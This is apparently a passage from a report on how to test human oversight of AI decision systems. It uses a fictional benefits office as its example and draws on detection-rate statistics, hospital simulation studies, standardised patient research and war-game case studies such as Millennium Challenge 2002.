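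The researchers told people with the generic model that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, these overseers had the information and the authority to step in but may have lacked the willingness.

The participants also had a reason to follow the models. The researchers paid them for picking good performers, not for being fair, and following either model would have earned most of them more money. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. So the results may reflect incentives as much as oversight. Recruiters and loan officers work under similar incentives, so this doesn't make the experiment unrealistic.

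EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual overseers are not enough, and recommends feedback to staff about their own decisions and clearer guidance on when to override AI. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment didn't test either. A follow-up could give half the overseers a rule for overriding and see whether their choices change.

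In an experiment reported in *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not increase their trust. Overseers like this will correct some of the AI's mistakes but miss the ones they would have made themselves. Designers should therefore plant some wrong recommendations that staff will find plausible and some that they won't.

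The Joint Research Centre's experiment also shows a limit of detection rates. No single choice of a man over a woman was a fault, and the bias appeared only when the researchers analysed thousands of choices together. If Westmere's AI system recommended suspending foreign claimants more often, a reviewer could read every file and find nothing wrong with any of them. To test for this, the designers would need to create pairs of files identical except for nationality, give the two versions to different caseworkers, and compare how often each version led to a suspension.

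### What 30 out of 40 means

Suppose Westmere's compliance officer reads all 200 March records as part of their normal work. The officer flags 30 of the 40 faulty records and 8 of the 160 sound ones. The detection rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 5%.

Forty faults are only a sample of all the faults that might have occurred, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, its two ends are

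(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Narrowing that to 5 points either side would take nearly 300 faults.

Even this is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the 40 faults are independent, and they aren't. An officer will probably catch most of the early confirmations or miss most of them, depending on whether the officer knows to compare the two times in the log. The ten records affected by the unsigned model version all depend on one signature in one register.

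Statisticians measure this with a correlation. At 0, knowing that the officer caught one missing reason doesn't help predict whether they will catch the next. At 1, the officer catches all ten or none. Nobody has measured the correlation for an office like Westmere, so the 0.35 used here is an assumption. With ten faults of each kind, dividing the 40 faults by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.35, which is 4.15, gives about 10. The 40 faults therefore carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. The interval widens to between 44% and 92%, so the oversight design could be missing more than half of all faults or fewer than one in ten.

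Adding more faults of the same four kinds barely helps. With 100 of each kind, the 400 faults would still count as only about 11. Forty faults spread across 20 kinds, two of each, would count as about 30 and narrow the interval to between 57% and 87%. Designers who have time to write 40 faults should therefore write a few faults of many kinds.

They should also report the results for each kind of planted case separately. The officer might have caught every missing reason, lost appeal and use of the unsigned model, but no early confirmations. That also comes to 75%, but it would mean any caseworker at Westmere can confirm suspensions without reading them and nobody will notice.

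Perfect scores need the same caution. If reviewers catch 30 faults out of 30, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which says that if something hasn't happened in *n* independent tries, 3 divided by *n* is a rough upper limit on how often it happens. An office that handles thousands of faulty cases a year could miss hundreds of them and still have a good chance of passing such a test.

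### When faults are rare

One in five of Westmere's records is faulty, which makes detection easier to measure but is probably a far higher rate than in a real office. The table shows how the same reviewer, with a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%, would perform in an office where one record in 200 is faulty.

| | One in 5 faulty | One in 200 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 200 | 4,000 |
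| Faulty records | 40 | 20 |
| Faulty records flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Sound records flagged | 8 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 79% | 7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. But in the second, whoever follows up the flags will investigate about 13 sound records for every faulty one, and after a few weeks they may well stop taking the flags seriously.

The false alarm rate in that office would have to fall below 0.4% for even half of the flags to be right. An exercise like Westmere can't show that anybody has achieved this. Even if the officer flagged none of the 160 sound records, the false alarm rate could still be nearly 2% by the rule of three, and at that rate about five flags in six would be wrong. Designers testing for rare faults should produce many more sound records, since these are easier to produce than faulty ones.

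People are usually worse at spotting rare faults than common ones, and the arithmetic so far doesn't account for this. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that much of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Volunteers who had pressed "no" hundreds of times were sometimes pressing it before they had finished looking. A reviewer who can reopen a file may therefore do better than the first study suggests, but a caseworker whose click immediately stops a payment may not.

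The most relevant evidence comes from a hospital, where Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast screening service's normal work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

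This is close to the comparison that matters for a synthetic deployment scenario. The images were the same and the readers were experts, yet the exercise made the service look much better than it was. Claim files may differ from mammograms because a reviewer can follow a checklist through them, but it would still be unwise to assume that the 75% at Westmere would hold in a real office.

### Planting cases in live work

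Airports routinely plant cases because real ones are rare. Very few passengers carry a bomb, so a security officer could look at X-rays for an entire career without seeing one. With threat image projection, the scanner's software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The officer presses a button to report it, and the machine then shows that the threat was fake. If the officer doesn't react, the machine reports the miss.

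Planting cases in real shifts measures detection amid the usual queues and boredom. It also makes threats seem less rare, which may improve detection. In laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards (*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, 2007).

A benefits office could do the same. Westmere's system would occasionally put an invented claimant in a caseworker's queue with a wrong recommendation, such as a suspension based on the wages of someone else with the same name. As soon as the caseworker decided, the system would reveal that the case was a test and cancel it. Four such cases a month would make up about 2% of the recommendations caseworkers receive, and the office would have 40 results in ten months.

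The planted cases must look like the real ones, and some of them should have nothing wrong with them, as in a folder of invented records.

A problem specific to live planting is that it may raise the detection rate it is meant to measure. If one real recommendation in 200 is wrong, Westmere's caseworkers would normally see about one error a month. With four planted errors they see five, so they have more reason to stay alert. The office therefore measures only how well they detect errors while planting is under way. If managers see a good result and end the programme to save money, the detection rate may fall, and they will no longer be able to tell.

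## What have simulations in hospitals and clinics revealed about hidden faults, and what have they missed?

Planted cases show whether staff catch faults the designers know about, but hospitals also use simulation to look for faults nobody has noticed yet. In an in situ simulation, a ward's staff treat a mannequin on the ward with their own equipment. If they can't find the right needle, they have probably discovered a latent safety threat, a hidden weakness that could contribute to harm when other things go wrong.

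None of this research involves AI, but it is useful here because the researchers counted the faults, compared them with ordinary incident reports and, in New Zealand, went back to ask whether anyone had fixed them.

### How a hospital drill works

Bentley, Meshel and colleagues (2022), in *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation*, describe 74 unannounced drills over two years at a New York hospital. A typical one went like this:

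1. Monthly emails had told staff to expect drills at some point, and that the aim was to study the system and the team rather than individuals.
2. The organisers checked the "no-go" rules they had agreed with each unit, and cancelled or moved the drill if one applied.
3. Somebody raised the alarm, and the cardiac arrest team responded as if to a real patient. The scenario usually lasted 5 to 15 minutes.
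4. The team spent 10 to 30 minutes in a debriefing while one of the organisers took notes.
5. Reviewers went through the notes and the video and logged each threat. They scored it from 1 to 4 for frequency and from 1 to 4 for severity, then multiplied the two. Anything above 8 counted as high risk.
6. The organisers passed each threat to whoever could deal with it, and emailed the participants about what had changed.

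The no-go rules exist to protect real patients nearby. *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation*, a review of published studies, lists simulated medicines and the misuse of staff, emergency call systems and patient records among the dangers to these patients.

In one New York drill, a nurse quickly fetched the kit for giving emergency drugs through a needle in the bone. The mannequin represented an adult, but the kit held only child-sized needles. The organisers had the kit restocked, and later that day staff used it on a real patient whose heart had stopped.

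Another drill revealed that breathing tubes were missing from a cart, although the signed stocking list included them. An auditor who read only the list would have passed the cart. Elsewhere in the hospital, a bedside button labelled "Code Blue" called the nursing station instead of the cardiac arrest team.

In *Simulation in the clinical setting*, Posner, Clark and Grant (2017) argue that the chance to discover faults like these defines an in situ simulation. They would call a session that merely takes place in a hospital room "on-site". Because nobody planted the faults, there is no complete list of them to check against, so a drill can't give a detection rate.

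### Testing a hospital before it opens

A new building is a good place for a drill because there are no patients to endanger and the combination of staff, equipment and rooms is untested. *Commissioning simulations to test new healthcare facilities* (Kaba and Barnes, 2019) describes such drills at a 300-bed hospital in Calgary that opened in stages from 2012.

In one rehearsal, ambulance crews answering an emergency call could not find the way in. They had assumed they should go to the emergency department's ambulance bays, which weren't in use yet. The hospital arranged tours for all the city's crews. Staff also discovered that some emergency call buttons were wired wrongly, and engineers fixed them before opening.

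A larger exercise combined a fire with a power cut. During a fire alarm, the lifts automatically returned to the main floor, so a woman who suddenly needed a caesarean could not have taken one from the maternity ward on the seventh floor to the operating theatres on the third. Returning the lifts is a sensible fire precaution, and the fault appeared only when two emergencies coincided. The hospital bought sleds for moving patients down the stairs and planned to keep a set of surgical supplies on the seventh floor. Its action list still showed confidence in the lifts as "not completed".

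Kaba and Barnes regret that the simulations started so late, when moving a wall would have cost too much. They think tabletop exercises and mock-ups during the design phase could have exposed badly planned rooms. Departments also kept inconsistent records of their drills, which made it hard to share the lessons with other hospitals.

An office about to switch on an AI system is in a similar position. At Westmere, the fictional benefits office, caseworkers could spend a day using their real logins to handle fictional claims before the system affects anyone's income.

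### Drills and incident reports reveal different faults

The children's intensive care unit at London's Royal Brompton Hospital kept records of both for years. *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) compared them.

Between April 2008 and April 2015 the unit ran 201 two-hour courses, with 1,144 participants. Each course included some teamwork training, a scenario based on a real event and a 45-minute debriefing with video. During the debriefing, participants and trainers named any latent threats they had noticed, and two trainers wrote them down. They recorded 44 threats, about one for every 4.6 courses.

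Staff had meanwhile filed 1,946 incident reports, counting from a year before the courses began. Only 24 of these incidents (1%) resembled a threat from the drills, and 34 of the 44 threats never appeared in an incident report. The kinds of problem were different too:

| Kind of problem | Share of the 44 threats | Share of the 806 incidents with a clear cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 36% | 17% |
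| Education and training | 27% | 1% |
| Equipment | 11% | 13% |
| Medication | 7% | 64% |
| Work and environment | 7% | 4% |
| Organisation and strategy | 7% | 1% |
| Systems and protocols | 5% | 2% |

Most of the medication incidents were errors in recording drugs or spillages of controlled drugs, which emergency simulations aren't designed to find. The unit rehearsed emergencies, so it found the faults that matter in emergencies. For example, a scenario about dangerously high potassium revealed that there was no insulin to treat it, that staff didn't know the protocol, and that some could not use the defibrillator. If the trainers had simulated a routine drug round at the end of a night shift, they would probably have found very different faults.

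Incident reports have their own bias, because people report events. If a nurse can't use a defibrillator, there is no event to report until a patient needs one, which may be why training gaps are so common in the drills and so rare in the reports.

Knight and colleagues treat the small overlap as a sign of the drills' unique value. This is partly right, but the 34 threats that never showed up as incidents could have several explanations. The unit may have fixed them in time, they may have been too unlikely to matter, or they may have caused trouble that nobody reported, since voluntary reporting captures only a minority of incidents. The data don't show which of these explanations apply.

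Some of the threats were certainly real. In a drill on catastrophic blood loss, staff collected the wrong unit of blood. Before staff repeated the drill, a real child received blood intended for another child.

The two methods also led to different remedies. About half the incident reports had no action plan, and 62% of the actions in the other half were reminders, emails and similar messages to staff. After the drills, messages made up 5% of the improvements, while 55% were new equipment or resources, such as a mobile phone loaded with the consultants' numbers. Experiencing a problem directly, such as spending three minutes looking for the keys to the drug cupboard, may make it easier for staff to see that an email won't fix it.

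After a drill showed that it had run out of a type of breathing monitor line, the unit changed how it ordered stock, but staff later reported three similar shortages. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically retest their fixes.

This is another reason not to build AI scenarios from incident records alone. Westmere's complaints file would be full of wrong payments, but it probably wouldn't show that nobody has the software supplier's weekend phone number, because nobody has needed it yet.

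### Why one hospital counts fifty times as many threats as another

*Interdisciplinary in situ simulation-based medical education in the emergency department* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2019) reports 366 threats from 35 drills at a hospital in Nepal. That is more than ten per drill, compared with about one for every five courses in London. The researchers counted individual slips each time they occurred, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean the Nepalese hospital was more dangerous. The total includes 27 interruptions to chest compressions and 22 failures to summarise the situation for the team. Only 13 threats concerned equipment.

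Bentley and colleagues counted repeated threats only once, so their teams' 27 failures to assign roles became one threat. This reduced "hundreds" of threats to 106, or 1.43 per drill. The Nepalese list contains 41 different kinds of problem, so the same method would give about 1.2 per drill, slightly fewer than in New York.

Two other studies fall in between. *IN SITU*, a study of emergency medicine, found about one threat per drill whether the organisers announced the drill (14 threats in 13 drills) or not (5 in 5). Five drills are too few to show that warning people makes no difference. In *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied a national programme in New Zealand, where 67 half-day courses of three simulations each revealed 885 threats, or about 4.4 per simulation.

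| Study | Threats per drill | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 0.2 (per course) | Threats that people named in the debriefing |
| *IN SITU* | 1.1 | Problems with medication, equipment, or resources and systems |
| Bentley and colleagues | 1.4 | Different kinds of problem, with repeats merged |
| Weller and colleagues | 4.4 | Entries on a structured form, including teamwork |
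| Shrestha and colleagues | 10.5 | Individual slips, each time they occurred |

A raw count is therefore a poor way to compare organisations. An office that reports 40 faults after an AI drill may just count more finely than one that reports four. Organisers should decide what counts as a fault before the drill, then report the number of kinds of fault and the number of occurrences.

Drills also tend to happen at convenient times. Shrestha and colleagues chose shifts or handovers when relatively many staff were present, and cancelled 7 of 42 planned drills because the department was too busy or had critically ill patients. This was right for the patients, but the drills could easily miss problems that arise only when everyone is overstretched. A benefits office that holds its drill in a quiet week could easily miss the same kind of problem.

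### Most of the faults were still there three months later

Weller and colleagues asked the clinicians who had organised the New Zealand courses what had happened to each threat after three months. They got answers for 278 threats, 28% of which had been resolved.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of problem. Staff had resolved 48% of the equipment threats and 42% of the layout or environment threats, but only 12% of the teamwork threats, the largest group. A hospital can buy coloured labels for its oxygen connectors within a week, but getting the emergency department and the blood bank to agree on how to order blood takes much longer, and several interviewees said the problem kept coming back.

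The seriousness of a threat made no significant difference to whether hospitals resolved it. Five of the researchers had rated each threat for likelihood and severity, and hospitals had resolved 26% of the moderate risks, 30% of the high ones and 32% of the extreme ones, leaving 13 of the 19 extreme risks unresolved. The hospitals never saw these ratings, so the figures don't show that they ignored the worst dangers. Staff seem to have fixed what was within their power.

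In interviews, 15 of the organisers explained what made problems hard to fix. One nurse asked the head of radiology about protective aprons and got no reply. Another interviewee said that nobody was responsible for working through the list of problems, so some got lost. At one hospital the organiser was the chief medical officer, who could raise problems with the hospital's leadership quickly. The odds of a fix fell by about a fifth with each additional 100 beds, although this result only just reached statistical significance. One possible reason is that staff at smaller hospitals could reach decision-makers more easily.

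The 28% figure is uncertain because only 20 of the 67 courses supplied follow-up data. The true rate could be anywhere from 9%, if hospitals resolved none of the other 607 threats, to 77%, if they resolved all of them. Organisers who had made progress may have been more likely to reply, which would make 28% too high. On the other hand, three months is a short time for a change that involves several departments.

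Bentley and colleagues, by contrast, say their team mitigated all 106 threats. They had advantages that many New Zealand organisers lacked, including two hospital committees that reviewed every threat. But they counted extra teaching and referral to senior managers as mitigation, and neither guarantees that the problem was fixed.

Faults in AI oversight are often more like the blood bank problem than the oxygen connectors. The unlawful benefit cancellations in Australia arose between a policy team and its lawyers, and neither group could have fixed the software alone. Before a drill on such a system, planners should find a senior person with authority over every department involved and book a date to run the same scenario again.

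### What clinicians say and what they do

People have to act in a drill, but in a tabletop exercise they only say what they would do. Medical researchers have measured how much difference this can make. They describe a case to a clinician and ask how he or she would handle it. They also send the clinician a covert standardised patient, an actor who pretends to be a real patient with the same case.

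The actors need careful preparation. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) describes studies in four countries that recruited local people and trained them for several weeks. Each actor had a script that covered even their family background and smoking habits. Soon after each visit, the actor answered a detailed questionnaire about what the clinician had asked, examined and prescribed.

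Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, used both interviews and visits from actors to test 340 health practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no medical degree. One case was a two-year-old with diarrhoea, for whom the right treatment is oral rehydration salts, which are cheap and prevent dehydration. When interviewers described the child, 72% of the practitioners said they would give the salts, often along with other drugs. When an actor came in as the child's father, only 17% gave them.

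The gap was just as large for harmful treatment. In the interview, 21% chose potentially harmful drugs, such as unnecessary antibiotics, without the salts, compared with 72% when they saw the actor. The practitioners had all agreed beforehand to a covert visit, so knowing they would be tested at some point was not enough to make them do what they had said they would.

Mohanan and colleagues describe a small gap between what providers said they would do for a child with pneumonia and what they did. In the interview, 12% prescribed drugs but no antibiotics, compared with 15% when the actor came. However, another 21% gave the actor no treatment, up from 5% in the interview. Some of them may have been right to wait, because the actors came without a child to examine. The researchers also had no data on referrals to hospital.

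In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, the interviewers acted out the case and asked practitioners to proceed as they would with a real patient, an instruction much like one a facilitator might give at the start of a tabletop exercise. Yet the practitioners used chest X-rays or sputum tests 47 percentage points more often in the interview than with the covert actor, according to Daniels and colleagues. In Delhi the difference was 62 points.

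Hypothetical cases are not always so misleading. An American trial, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), used covert actors to check two other measures of the quality of care: doctors' answers to written cases and medical records. The doctors' answers came closer to what the actors reported than the records did, according to *Vignette Research Methodology*. This is a problem for anyone who audits from files. Westmere's records can show that a caseworker wrote down a good reason, but not whether the caseworker had thought of it before confirming the suspension.

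### Why people don't do what they know

If clinicians already know the right treatment, teaching it again is unlikely to help much. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, a study of three African countries, notes that past research found limited effects from on-the-job training.

*What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) tested three other explanations in a randomised trial with more than 2,000 Indian providers. Actors asked for rehydration salts, asked for antibiotics or expressed no preference. Some of those with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, which removed the provider's profit. The researchers also gave free salts to providers in half the towns to keep them in stock.

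When the father stated no preference, 28% of providers gave the salts, compared with 55% when he asked for them. Providers thought only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, but in household surveys they were the most popular treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this mistaken belief explains 42% of the failures to prescribe the salts, while being out of stock explains 6% and the profit motive 5%.

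Something similar could happen in an office that uses AI. Westmere's caseworkers may know they should read the file first but believe their manager cares mostly about speed. In a discussion with the manager present, they will probably describe the procedure correctly. Asking them privately what they think the manager wants, and then asking the manager, would be more informative.

### What this means for tabletop exercises

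The figures from Bihar don't carry over directly to an office or a government department, where people have more training and colleagues who may notice what they do. But the figures still suggest treating good and bad results from a tabletop exercise differently. A bad result is worth acting on, because if nobody in the room knows who can stop the AI system, they are unlikely to stop it in a real emergency. When everyone agrees that they would pause the system within the hour, the exercise has shown only that they know what they should do.

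Watching simulated scenarios also seems to reveal more ways for a process to fail than brainstorming does. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees*, a paper on equipment in a simulation centre, cites research with this result.

A tabletop exercise can include some action with little effort. When somebody says "We would pause the system", the facilitator can open a test copy and ask them to do it. If their account doesn't have permission, everyone will know within a couple of minutes.

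## What have war games and crisis exercises taught, and how have they misled?

In most tabletop exercises, the facilitator reads out the next event regardless of what the participants have just decided. In a war game, their decisions change what happens next, and an opposing team tries to beat them. Armed forces have played such games for centuries and have sometimes drawn badly wrong conclusions from them. Governments also run large pandemic exercises, and Covid-19 severely tested what those had achieved. None of this evidence comes from AI, but the mistakes are easy to repeat in an AI exercise.

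### How a war game works

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, borrows a definition from the game designer Peter Perla. A war game is a model or simulation of warfare without real forces, in which events affect the decisions of players on opposing sides and those decisions affect events. A typical game goes like this:

1. A sponsor, such as a navy's planning staff, sets the question. It might be whether a plan to relieve a besieged island would work.
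2. Designers write the scenario, including each side's forces and what each side knows.
3. The players split into teams. By convention Blue is the home side and Red is the enemy. Each team plans its move in private.
4. Umpires, often called Control, compare the moves and decide what happened, such as which ships found each other and which ones sank.
5. The umpires tell each team only what it would know in reality, and the next move begins.
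6. Afterwards, players and analysts try to work out why events went as they did.

The umpires' beliefs affect the game at the fourth step. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, the umpires follow fixed rules and look up the result of each clash in a table, so the results depend on the beliefs of whoever wrote the table. In a freely assessed game, the umpires use their judgement. If they need the game to reach a certain situation by the afternoon, they start from that situation and work backwards to what "must" have happened. Rubel thinks free games are good at exposing defects in a plan but can't show who would win.

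Suppose that Westmere, the invented benefits office, plays as Blue against a Red team of fraudsters who have learned to fool its AI system. Blue decides to pause the system and check every claim by hand. No table shows whether the backlog would become a scandal in three days or three weeks, so an umpire has to choose. If the umpire believes that pausing does little harm, the players will come away believing it too.

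Rubel, who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, accepts dice for events that are a matter of chance, such as whether a radar detects a ship, but not as a substitute for everything a game's designers left out. In one student game at the college, a small Red force scored a hit only when a ten-sided die showed a one or a two. Red rolled five hits in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, and crushed a larger Blue fleet. A frustrated Blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game".

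### What can a game establish?

Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can reveal what might happen and how one event could lead to another, but it can't prove that any of it would happen. He argues that games are still worth playing because some problems are too poorly understood to calculate. A game lets people see connections of geography, timing and politics that they would otherwise miss.

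Some discoveries from games are more solid. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally, when it had expected the help to arrive without a request. This finding was about the rules for federal help, so it was true however the game ended.

Indicative knowledge is also easy to distort, as Rubel admits. No accepted criteria distinguish a sound game from a worthless one, and he thinks organisational politics too often determines which important games count as successes. Players also behave differently when nobody can die. In Cold War games, Blue players regularly left groups of amphibious ships in exposed positions and lost them. No captain was there to protest, and the game would end before anyone had to deal with the loss.

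Rubel does not count a discussion as a war game. If the only data are what the participants said, he classes the event as what insiders call a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". Most AI exercises held so far would belong in that category. His classification seems a little harsh, since the state agency could have learned about federal help in a discussion too.

A working group of seventeen experienced wargamers set out separate criteria for a game's validity and utility in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). By these criteria, a game is valid if its sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive the design, the players play it as designed, the analysis and reporting are honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts it as valid. Utility requires that people act on the information with an observable effect on national security, and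 that participants gain something. Utility can be negative, because a convincing game can lead to a bad decision.

The group's most useful idea is that the opposite of a valid game is one that looks valid and deceives whoever relies on it. The deception need not be deliberate. Downes-Martin and colleagues say three conditions were present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: people thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected to reproduce their result exactly. War games meet all three conditions, so the group recommends an independent board to review each game, a real possibility that Blue will lose, and a rule that sponsors may play Red but never Blue or umpire.

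The fourth condition for validity is odd, though, because a sponsor could make a game invalid by refusing to accept an embarrassing result. The group calls its definitions necessary but insufficient. They rest on practitioners' judgement, without a test of whether games that meet them lead to better decisions.

Another approach is to play a simple game many times under controlled conditions. Most war games are played only once, so nobody can tell whether the result was typical or unusual. Rubel says researchers have run simple games repeatedly to study how commanders share information, and that this produced valid statistical data. The method would suit a narrow question about oversight, such as whether Westmere's AI system would be paused sooner if caseworkers had the authority to pause it than if the decision were left to the manager.

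This takes a lot of games. If teams paused the system in time in 5 out of 10 games under one rule and 8 out of 10 under the other, a gap that large would still arise by chance about a third of the time if the rules were equally good. If the true rates were 50% and 80%, an experiment would need about 40 games under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Senior officials won't play 80 games, so the players would probably be students or junior staff, and the game would have to leave out much of what makes a real crisis confusing. (AI models could play hundreds of times, but they may not behave as officials do.)

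Repeating games also helps only if the games are alike. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined findings from many different games, weighting them by how often they came up. In practice it was counting senior experts' comments, and because the same people tended to attend game after game, one person's favourite opinion could look like a repeated finding.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

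The best-known dispute about umpiring concerns Millennium Challenge, an exercise U.S. Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. It combined live forces with computer simulation and involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly with the help of superior information.

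Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red forces in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that imagined a Gulf conflict in 2007. He described what happened in a secret memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon received a request to declassify the memo in 2013 and took eleven years to release part of it.

Blue had sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper, Red's commander, tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. When more Blue amphibious ships came through the straits the next morning, he decided to strike first, with ships, aircraft and missiles together. He sent his most important messages by courier instead of radio, and airfield towers signalled with flashing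 lights. According to the National Security Archive, Red defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, launching some of its attacks from commercial ships.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and judged that Blue's losses included major warships and amphibious ships. Control ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper's memo, it based this on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". Van Riper describes a revision of the losses so that play could go on, whereas popular accounts often have the organisers restarting the game with a refloated fleet.

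The constraints on Red then grew:

- Between 21:00 and 09:00, Red could not start a significant attack. Under one version of the night rules, Blue could.
- From 29 July the exercise director gave orders to Red's staff over Van Riper's head. The simulation had to match live events with fixed times, so the staff discussed switching off an air-defence unit that was close to the route of Blue's aircraft.
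- The director refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons because this did not fit the character he was playing. Van Riper thought it clearly did.
- Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so Control told Red to script a surrender on two of them.
- Blue could not find Red's commander. Control scripted his location every day from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August.

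The organisers had a reasonable case for some of this. Thousands of people were waiting to carry out live operations, and stopping the exercise in its first days would have wasted most of it. If the command also wanted to learn whether a headquarters could plan a landing with the new software, it needed the exercise to continue as far as the landing. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer said officials had constrained Van Riper in some places to make the experiment possible and left him free in others.

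But this defends only the decision to continue, not the claim by a spokesman for the command, Captain John Carman, that the game had properly validated all the major concepts it tested. By Van Riper's account, Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win from 29 July, so a Blue victory after that date could not validate a concept for defeating such an enemy. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had limited free play to deliver a Blue win.

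In missile defence, for example, Blue's navy fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success in shooting down missiles.

His own victory also calls for some caution. He was a party to the dispute, and he acknowledges in his memo that Red's forces may have been too strong from the start or that the simulation may have left them with more than they should have had. The simulation also contained an error that prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the naval expert removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. A single game can't show how often the attack would succeed, but this one provided useful indicative knowledge, in Rubel's sense, by showing that Blue had no good answer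 to a sudden attack from several directions.

### Umpires who protect a plan

Umpires are sometimes right to overrule a war game's result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff played through their plan in a war game, and the umpires brought back an aircraft carrier that simulated American bombers had sunk. Historians have often cited this as a sign of arrogance, but Rubel defends the umpires because the sinking came from an improbable dice roll for a type of bomber that had generally been ineffective against ships.

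In his view, the serious mistake came at another point in the game. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway, and the planners seem to have ignored the question. Their plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write a new one. But they could at least have ordered more searches toward the area where the American carriers were waiting in the real battle, and they didn't.

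When umpires overrule a result in a war game, they should record the result and their reason for overruling it, and nobody should then use the game's outcome as evidence that the plan works. A facilitator in an AI governance exercise would be doing the same thing as these umpires by ruling that an emergency shutdown worked because the rest of the afternoon's sessions depend on it.

Rubel calls unwelcome findings like the one before Midway "whispers". Organisations may ignore them even when games produce them repeatedly. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College indicated that an American fleet sailing from Hawaii to relieve the Philippines would have to capture island bases on the way. Supporters of sailing there directly still prevailed until the mid-1930s. Rubel recommends that someone without a stake in the plan analyse the game and report directly to the head of the sponsoring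 organisation, before the staff can soften the findings.

### Stand-ins for the people who decide

Senior decision-makers are busy, so other people often play them in war games. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small group of experts played the US national leadership in a crisis on the brink of war. The game's directors pressed the group to decide quickly, and it did. This allowed US commanders to strike first and win overwhelmingly, and the assessment afterwards was that fast, networked command was highly valuable. Rubel, who was watching, thought the group's portrayal of national leadership was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. A real president might have spent the decisive hours consulting allies.

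In the Millennium Challenge war game, the Red team wanted to keep Blue guessing about whether Red's general was acting for his government or against it. The controllers limited this strategy for the first two days because key people from other US agencies had real jobs and couldn't work on the problem full-time. This removed a good part of the exercise's test of diplomacy.

Senior participants can cause trouble too. Downes-Martin and colleagues want organisers to recruit them to lead teams, but to stop them from derailing the game to pursue their own agendas. Without them, a deputy in an AI governance exercise might agree within ten minutes to switch off a profitable AI system, when the real decision would belong to a chief executive who might spend all morning asking what it would cost.

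### Rehearsing for influenza

In 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. Its final report found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The finding was correct, and the government had it more than two years before Covid-19. *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* (Peters) reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard the government had kept the lessons secret from local councils. Councils would be responsible for much of the work in a real pandemic, so the secrecy made the exercise less useful.

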